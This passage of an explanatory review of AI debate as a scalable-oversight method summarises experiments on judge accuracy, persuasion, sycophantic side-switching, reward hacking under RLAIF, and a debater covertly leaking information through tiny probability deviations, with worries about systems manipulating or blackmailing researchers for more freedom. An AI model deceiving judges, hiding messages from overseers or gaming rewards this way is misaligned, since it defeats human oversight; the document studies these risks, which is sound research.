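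The liar had to name its false digit at the start. In a version where it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel games. The successful lies clustered around a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

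Later researchers tested debate in language, mostly using questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words that the judge had not read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first such tests in 2022 with human debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported a better result with longer debates. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round, debaters could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story, revealing at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important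 argument or quotation. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear gain with model debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one most likely to persuade.

| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate |
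|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human figures come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts in the test phase. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it.

The model judge was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the text. Khan and colleagues also point out that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have had no way to find out. The experiment shows that judges can usually choose correctly when the decisive evidence is short, genuine and easy to understand.

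### Removing the information gap

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would still help if the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine sets before four judges of different strength. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with neither debate nor the article. But judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

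On the mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, the gain from debate largely disappeared. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than on its own, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate (p = 0.037, the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Debate still beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since half of all consultants argue for a wrong answer.

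The study also tested what happened when the stronger model chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. When the model chose a wrong answer, the judge was much more likely to notice the error if an opponent argued against it. When the model chose the right answer, an opponent made the judge somewhat more likely to reject it. A developer might accept that trade-off, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

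The lack of gain has two plausible explanations. Debate may convey little to a judge who already has all the information. The judges may also have been bad at using debates, since developers train language models to answer questions and rarely train them to weigh opposing arguments. Kenton and colleagues favoured the second explanation and suggested training models specifically to judge.

### When a critic helps

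Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal studied this question in May 2026 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They showed the judge everything except the official solution and assigned no model a false position. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the proposer's solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

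Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *f* the times it gave it wrongly, and *m* the times it should have given it and didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and a lazy judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 74 per cent, but its F1 score is 0.85 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

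Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The solving rates in the table are for each model working alone, and the last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Solving rate, debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, in consultancy and in debate |
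|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

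When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pairing's judge simpler instructions, its performance improved in consultancy and hardly changed in debate. This reduced debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and they treat the lower figure as the safer estimate.

Pairings gained when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In both pairings that failed to gain, the critic had nothing useful to add because it was about as good at this as a judge who saw only the solution. The difference in solving ability does not explain which pairings gained. It was just under nine points for both the first Qwen pairing and gpt-oss, yet one gained 14 points and the other nothing measurable.

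In the pairings that gained from debate, the judges also nearly always tested the critic's objection, for instance by running through the example it gave. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the disagreement instead. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. However, the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough.

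#### What the judge took from the critic

In a further test, Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with the 122B model, which is as strong as the debaters, and gave it the same transcripts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 in debate. The benefit of debate came from the critic, which had already brought the weaker judge close to the stronger one's level. In all three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic.

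This is good news for defenders of debate, because a weak judge could use almost all of a stronger model's knowledge. The logic puzzles are the best example, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of them. But the critics in this study were free to agree with a correct solution, and they were neither told to mislead nor rewarded for it. A judge that ends up as accurate as an honest critic might also follow a dishonest one. The Opus pairing gives some reason to worry. Compared with seeing the solution alone, reading the critic's opening view made the judge 33 points more likely to accept correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept incorrect ones.

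Continuing the debate after the critic's first response added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the solution and that response did as well as those who read the whole debate, and in the successful pairings their verdicts matched 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. A single criticism would therefore be enough for checking answers. But these experiments barely test the mechanism behind the theory, in which the debaters narrow a dispute step by step until the judge can settle it.

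The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The pairings that gained also contained the most capable models, so general capability may account for part of the pattern. The two null results rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but not smaller ones. Every problem had a solution that a computer could check, which is not true of a research plan or a policy recommendation.

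### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues compared people with models in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair, on supersonic flight, concerned whether United States policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

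Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments, only one of which was the basic test of a single judge reading a debate. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate (p = 0.028). Those percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 people right beforehand and 53 afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The debate group still finished only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could easily be chance in groups of this size.

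Model judges showed no consistent benefit. The table gives results for models that Carro and colleagues had not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
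| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so they had little left to learn from a debate. People improved more but ended far behind most of the models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of judge from the effect of how much the judge knew at the start. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. On that reading, the human result resembles the experiments on hidden stories, because the human judges also lacked information, although nobody had deliberately withheld it.

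To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold true or false beliefs about each subject. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, but did not significantly help the other three large models. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because each model was told both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

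Gemma-3-4B's result is more troubling because the model began with no assigned belief and had plenty of room to improve, yet debate left its accuracy slightly below chance. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar decline with another small Gemma model. Evidently, a judge can be swayed by arguments even when it is too weak to benefit from them.

When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent for individuals to 65.3 per cent for groups. Among model judges, no voting method produced a significant gain, and increasing a panel from three to seven judges made no reliable difference.

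Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and each question depended on a fact rather than a long chain of reasoning. The debaters also had to defend whichever statement they received, so they could not search for the claim a judge was most likely to get wrong, as a debater trained to win might.

### When one debater is stronger

Most of these experiments matched debaters of equal or nearly equal ability. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also set stronger models against weaker ones, to rate how persuasive each model was. Irving et al. had such mismatches in mind when they warned of lies that the weaker side cannot refute. A better judge would not solve this, because the judge would never hear the refutation.

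The rating system used for chess players shows how quickly a difference in strength could outweigh the advantage of telling the truth. Khan and colleagues adapted it to debate by giving each model one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. If the honest debater's rating is *H* and the liar's is *L*, the probability that the judge sides with honesty is

1 / (1 + 10^((*L* − *H*)/400)).

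When the same model argued both sides in the tests, the honest side generally had the higher rating, so it won more often than not. That advantage between equally capable debaters does not guarantee that honesty will win against a more capable liar. Under the rating formula, an honest debater would win about 24 per cent of debates against a liar rated 200 points higher, and 9 per cent against one rated 400 points higher. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measured results.

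Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that debate between a large model and a much smaller one caught fewer of the large model's deceptions than the small model did by checking alone. Their hackathon study is weak evidence, with only 73 usable samples.

Besides self-play, the usual remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. A debater could then see that its opponent was lying, but might still be unable to prove this to the judge. An opponent that believed its own false claim would show no sign of lying.

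A model that debates itself may argue one side better than the other. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that this may handicap whichever copy has to defend a falsehood. Experiments with such models could therefore make debate look more reliable than it would be with a skilled liar. Even an honest debater who is as capable as the liar can lose to an obfuscated argument.

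### Judging superhuman debaters

Researchers can't yet run the most important experiment, in which people judge debates between systems far more capable than any expert. If nobody knows the right answers, researchers can't measure how often the judges are right. They instead use an experimental design called sandwiching, which Julian Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. They choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, then test whether non-experts with an AI's help can match the experts. If so, the same method of using AI help might let experts supervise an AI that surpasses them.

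That last step assumes that superhuman arguments will resemble the arguments in the tests, only about harder subjects. Irving and colleagues gave an example of how this might work. Two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, and they eventually narrow the dispute to a short inference. Both accept that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but one debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that her position is inconsistent.

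They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. A debater might slip in a step that sounds logical but isn't. The debate might run to 100 statements when the judge can keep only three in mind at once. The experiments do little to answer these questions because their debates are short. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues' debates could run to about 600. Kenton and colleagues also list people's ability to follow superhuman arguments as a key uncertainty.

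The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified suggests that a wider gap between critic and judge could both help and hinder judging. A superhuman critic would know far more than its judge, so it would have more to contribute, but the judge would also find its claims harder to check. The effect of a wider gap depends on whether critics can keep turning what they know into objections that a person can test. Critics can often do this for a programming error, by supplying an input that makes the program fail, but they may not be able to do it for advice about a country's economy over twenty years.

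Judges may not need to decide every debate if they know when they can't judge reliably. Irving and colleagues thought that honest ignorance would be acceptable, but that successful lies could be disastrous. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts that human judges held with less than 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of them. The same threshold worked less well for Carro and colleagues, whose confident judges were still wrong about a quarter of the time. A developer who relied on judges' confidence would need to know which of these results applied to their case.

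Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate to reward a model, developers measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Measuring the critic's advantage requires questions with known answers, so developers of a superhuman system could measure it only on questions that people can already settle. They would have to hope that the result carried over to other questions.

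## Winning the argument and telling the truth

Training by debate reinforces whatever wins the judge's verdict. That may be a true answer, but it may also be a confident tone or an appeal to what the judge already believes. Critics therefore expect debate to produce skilled persuaders. Defenders reply that when a debater uses a trick, its opponent can win by exposing it to the judge.

### How training could reward persuasion

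The critics' argument has four steps:

1. A debater's reward is the judge's verdict, because developers have no direct measure of honesty to reward.
2. The verdict depends partly on things other than the truth.
3. Training reinforces whatever wins more often.
4. If misleading the judge wins more often than informing the judge, training will produce debaters that mislead.

The first step just describes the game. Irving and colleagues accepted the second step and gave the example of belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable instead of by its logic. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob can pursue only one line of argument in response. If that line rests on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, the judge rejects a sound argument and Bob loses.

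The third step doesn't require intent to deceive. If debaters who open with flattery win slightly more often than those who don't, training will gradually make flattery more common. Irving and colleagues point out that other systems trained by reinforcement learning are open to the same kind of reward hacking.

Irving and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce belief bias. Developers could give more weight to the judges who are less prone to it, whom psychologists can partly identify with tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Better instructions might also help, because people can score higher on science tests when told to draw on knowledge instead of belief. But skilled debaters would also learn to influence the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues thought this influence would help if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and would do harm otherwise.

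### What an opponent changes

The fourth step is the disputed one. A misleading claim that would convince a judge who heard only one side may fail once an opponent explains the flaw.

Whether this is enough depends on how persuasive each side can be. As an illustration, suppose one debater defends the true answer and the other defends a false one, and the honest debater wins with probability

s(*d* + *h* − *f*).

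Here *d* is the advantage of arguing for the truth, *h* is the honest side's persuasive skill, and *f* is the false side's. The logistic function, s(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50 per cent. The formula is a simplification, and the numbers below are hypothetical.

| Situation | *d* | *h* − *f* | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 1 | 0 | 73% |
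| False side leads by 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| False side leads by 2 | 1 | −2 | 27% |
| Honest side leads by 2 | 1 | 2 | 95% |
| Equal skill, but the judge cannot see the advantage of truth | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the original design, debaters choose which answer to defend, so these percentages affect what they learn. Two debaters that both give the true answer each win half the time. If they were equally skilled, one that switched to a false answer would win only 27 per cent of its debates, and training would push it back towards the truth. If the false side had a lead of two, switching would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent, and training would teach it to lie. Honesty is the better strategy only when *d* + *h* − *f* is above zero.

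Self-play doesn't guarantee this, because *h* and *f* can differ even when both debaters are copies of one model. Some techniques, such as a confident tone or a vivid example, work for either side, but others favour one. A liar can choose whichever false answer the judge would most like to hear, while the honest debater has to defend the true answer even if it is unwelcome. But the honest debater's account already fits every fact the judge might check, and the liar has to keep inventing explanations, as in the game with the hidden photograph of a cat. Critics and defenders of debate disagree about which of these advantages will matter more as models improve.

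Over a long training run, a small difference in how fast the two sides improve could decide the result. Suppose *d* is 1, both sides start with equal skill, and each round of training adds 0.10 to *h* and 0.12 to *f*. The honest side wins half the time after 50 rounds and only 27 per cent of the time after 100. If the gains were swapped, it would win 95 per cent of the time after 100 rounds.

The advantage of truth, *d*, may also shrink. A judge who can't follow the arguments can't tell which side the facts support, so *d* falls towards zero. The false side would then win most debates with even a small lead in persuasive skill.

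The 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues support the defenders' view. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, so in the formula *h* rose faster than *f*. But those results depended on verified quotations. Without them, *f* might have risen considerably.

### Manipulating the judge

Irving and colleagues were uneasy about training a system to be as convincing as possible, because it resembles training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both acted honestly, but concluded that this would make the problem worse and kept the game zero-sum. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance to reward it directly, so debaters with a shared reward could tell lies that sounded consistent with each other.

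"AI safety via debate" also considers a mind hack, in which an AI uses only text to get a person to do something dangerous. The paper suggests that a single short sentence is unlikely to achieve this. If the rules kept statements short, a hack would take several turns, and the opponent could win by warning the judge. Developers might also notice the first successful hacks, for instance if a debater suddenly started winning every time it spoke first. But they would notice too late if the first successful hack also freed the system from their control.

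A judge might be safe from manipulation because the debaters never attempt it, or because an opponent stops any debater who does. Ideally both would be true. Irving and colleagues worried about a system that was safe only for the first reason, since it would probably not recover if one debater suddenly became dishonest.

A similar worry came up in 2025, when the UK AISI team published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, its plan for using debate to train a research assistant. One reader commenting on the online version doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle into explaining subtle truths about alignment to the judge, and thought they were more likely to end up competing to manipulate the judge.

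Marie_DB, who worked on the plan, was also unsure that honesty would win and wanted to see experiments with models better at debate. But she expected recursive debate, which narrows the dispute to a single subclaim, to favour honesty more than ordinary human debate does, because the opponent can single out a manipulative argument that would otherwise be buried among many other claims, and win on it alone. Narrowing also lets a dishonest debater steer the dispute towards one of the judge's blind spots, however.

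Developers could look for signs of a manipulation contest by asking judges for their opinion after every statement. Irving and colleagues proposed this check for a different purpose, to test whether debates converge. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end, the debate isn't working, and the cause might be two debaters manipulating the judge in turn. But a judge's view could also be stable because one side has completely fooled them, so convergence would not rule out manipulation.

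The plan includes some protection against persuasion. UK AISI restricts it to systems that are not extremely superhuman and excludes questions involving value judgements. One copy of the system would answer developers' questions, and the developers would log these conversations and watch for manipulation. UK AISI says a complete safety case would also have to consider whether this copy could persuade or blackmail researchers into giving it more freedom.

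The plan works only if a few wrong answers do little damage, and Marie_DB called this its weakest part. One reason she gave was that the system might persuade people to lift the restrictions. A debate opponent can object to a manipulative argument, but this offers little protection if the system persuades staff outside the debate.

### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

Most experiments treat a debater as lying whenever it defends the wrong answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) objected that lying also requires believing the claim is false. A debater that believed a wrong answer might defend it just as well as its opponent defended the right one. So they tested whether models argue better for positions they hold.

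They started with 300 questions that had no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. To find out what o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash believed, they asked each model every question five times and then tried a reworded version. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers to both versions. The models then debated one another in three turns of about 200 words each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates.

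All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. This supports the central claim of debate, at least if arguing against a belief counts as lying.

A second comparison had the opposite result. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written about the same question, one supporting the debater's belief and one opposing it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which was which. For all four debater models, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples, and to attack the opponent more.

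Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people. They add that practice makes lying easier for people, but nobody knows whether any of this carries over to AI. If it does, training could remove the disadvantage the models had when arguing against their beliefs. None of the models had learned from the judge's verdicts in these debates, so the study couldn't show whether training would remove it or lead them to exploit the judge's errors.

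The two comparisons also used different judges, and one counted wins in whole debates while the other rated single arguments. The judge's own opinions may explain part of the first result. When Carro and colleagues repeated a question with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time. They took this as a sign that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions, but they did not measure those beliefs. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better than usual.

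#### Choosing the judge's side

The study also tested whether models would abandon their beliefs to please a judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with the model, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was given a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when the judge wasn't described.

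This behaviour, called sycophancy, is what one would expect from the critics' argument, although training by debate had not caused it here. It would be a particular problem in the original game, where debaters choose their own answers. Both debaters might choose the answer the judge wanted to hear, leaving neither with a reason to challenge it. A debater that defended the truth instead could win only by changing the judge's mind.

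#### Persuasion without an opponent

Having an opponent did not consistently prevent sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where they argued alone, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Models in consultancy were also more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The judge's verdicts were less consistent in consultancy, where it chose the same side 77.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that a single speaker could more easily move the judge away from its own view.

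Studies of persuasion often measure how far one speaker can change a listener's mind. In the illustrative formula, these measurements are evidence about *h* or *f* separately, but the result of a debate depends on the difference between them. A debate between two copies of an AI could still favour the truth even if the AI were far more persuasive than any human expert. If its skill were mainly in making falsehoods attractive, adding an opponent might not help. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to test the same model on both sides of a question, against an equally able opponent, before a judge who doesn't know the answer.

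### Steering a judge with true statements

Suppose an AI research assistant recommends the better of two experiments and wins a debate about its choice. It could defend the choice with many true statements, and it opens with examples of safety checks that delayed useful work. The judge correctly approves the experiment but also comes away with a lower opinion of safety checks, which the debate was not about.

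In September 2026, Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue analysed this kind of influence in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They give a debater two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is to win the debate, and the latent objective, Ψ, is some other effect that the debater wants its statements to have. The debater tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. The debater also has to keep its expected task performance above some acceptable level. If many different arguments would win, it can choose among them for their effect on Ψ. A check that looks only at the verdict won't detect this.

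The problem arises in a version of doubly-efficient debate for computations that involve chance. At each step, Alice states the probability of a certain result. Bob can accept her figure or stop the debate and challenge it. If he challenges it, the judge estimates the probability by taking many samples and rules against Alice if her figure is too far off. The judge has to allow a small margin of error, so Alice can misstate the probability slightly without losing the challenge.

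Suppose the true probability at one step is 50 per cent, and the judge allows an error of one percentage point. Alice can report 50.5 per cent if the answer to some unrelated yes-or-no question is "yes", and 49.5 per cent if it is "no". Bob has no reason to challenge either figure, because both are within the allowed error and the judge would rule in Alice's favour. Over many steps, her small deviations could reveal the answer to the unrelated question.

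The amount of information Alice reveals grows with the number of steps and with the square of the deviation, until she has revealed everything about the hidden answer. If she halves the deviation, each step reveals a quarter as much, so she needs four times as many steps to reveal the same amount. A long debate therefore lets her communicate more extra information without risking the verdict.

This mathematical result is about disclosing information rather than persuading the judge, who might not notice the pattern or know how to interpret it. Holland, Zhu and Xue suggest that the latent objective could instead be to move the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target, which would be closer to the research assistant example. They also cite work by Hu and colleagues showing that language models can manipulate beliefs through their use of evidence, without making directly false claims.

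As a partial remedy, they propose checking Alice's figures over a sliding window of several steps, because a deviation too small to challenge at one step may be detectable if it continues in the same direction. This would require more work from the judge and limit only the kind of disclosure they studied. It also needs a correct figure for comparison, and there is no obvious equivalent for deciding which true examples an honest debater should have chosen or in what order.

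A correct verdict may show only that the honest side's combined advantage in truth and persuasive skill was large enough to win. A debater could argue for the right answer and still win partly by manipulating the judge. Rewarding that win might reinforce the debater's skill at manipulation as well as its accuracy.

### Cooperating to resolve disagreements

Another response is to stop rewarding models for beating each other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted methods that mediators use to help people in a dispute reach agreement. The procedure begins with two models that have given different answers to the same question:

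1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depends.
2. Each model reconsiders how likely its answer is to be correct, then keeps it or adopts the other model's answer.
3. The models explain their positions and repeat the process until they agree or run out of turns.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

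Jiang and colleagues tested this method on three sets of expert-level questions. The judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate. They included only cases in which at least one of the two models started with the correct answer, so a judge picking between the two starting answers at random would be right about half the time. The standard debates apparently gave the judge little or no help.

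In their version of debate, unlike the original, each model had to keep defending its first answer, even if it later found a mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well cooperation would perform relative to debate in which models could choose or abandon their answers.

The reason cooperation can help a weak judge is easy to express mathematically. Let *T* be the probability that the models agree on the true answer, *A* the probability that they agree on a false one, and *D* the probability that they still disagree at the end. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a false answer an "agreement trap". If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, and picks the correct side of a remaining disagreement with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy is approximately

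*T* + *qD*.

In their version of debate the models never agree, so *D* is 1 and the accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both methods, cooperation does better whenever *T*/(*T* + *A*) is greater than *q*, meaning the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's decisions.

Suppose the models agree on the truth in 50 per cent of cases, agree on a falsehood in 20 per cent, and still disagree in 30 per cent. If the judge can only guess, cooperation is accurate 65 per cent of the time and debate 50 per cent. The accuracy of cooperation depends much more on the models than on the judge, which is useful when the models are far more capable than the judge and are trying to find the truth.

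Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that cooperation and debate are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. But debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing a false answer, an incentive that cooperation lacks. Suppose two dishonest models agree on a false answer in 80 per cent of cases, agree on the truth in 10 per cent, and disagree in the other 10 per cent. A judge who accepts every answer they agree on and guesses when they disagree would be right only 15 per cent of the time.

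## What training to win has produced

Only experiments that train debaters on a judge's verdicts can show whether the debaters become more truthful or just more convincing. Researchers had run few such experiments before 2026, but they already knew the danger of training a model without an opponent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval can reward answers that are convincing but wrong.

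### Training with and without an opponent

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether an opponent makes a difference. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained further on people's verdicts, partly because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then moved the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. They trained a consultant in the same way, but without an opponent.

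Training made both models better at winning. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points in debate (p < 10⁻⁶) but did not change in consultancy.

The trained debater also quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before training, while 98 per cent of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, as a new judge. Success with the old judge predicted success with the new one almost perfectly for debaters (a correlation of 0.98) but much less well for consultants (0.51), which suggests that the consultant had learned some tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

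The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time when it read debates, and 75 per cent of the time when it read speeches for both answers but neither side's writer had seen the other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment could not test whether training by debate teaches a model to choose true answers.

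### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answers to competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2024 study in which untrained debaters gave judges little help with mathematics.

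One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles:

1. As the proposer, it reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether the final answer is correct.
4. The judge repeats this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

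Training updated the debating model in both roles but never changed the judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the problems held back for testing. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

The researchers compared debate with a baseline that had no critic, so the proposer's reward depended on the judge's opinion of the solution alone. They also trained a model on the answer key to estimate the best result they could expect. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure progress.

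#### Measuring the judge

If the judge accepts more and more answers, the proposer may be getting better at mathematics or better at fooling the judge. To distinguish these, Kenton and colleagues compared the verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The researchers treat a falling MCC as evidence of reward hacking.

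The measure falls whichever side is fooling the judge. In this hypothetical example, 75 of 100 answers are correct throughout.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of all answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 70 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 80% | 0.58 |
| The proposer fools the judge | 74 of 75 | 3 of 25 | 96% | 0.24 |
| The critic fools the judge | 40 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 41% | 0.43 |

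#### The main result

Without a critic, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, but its MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
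| Answer key | 77.3% |

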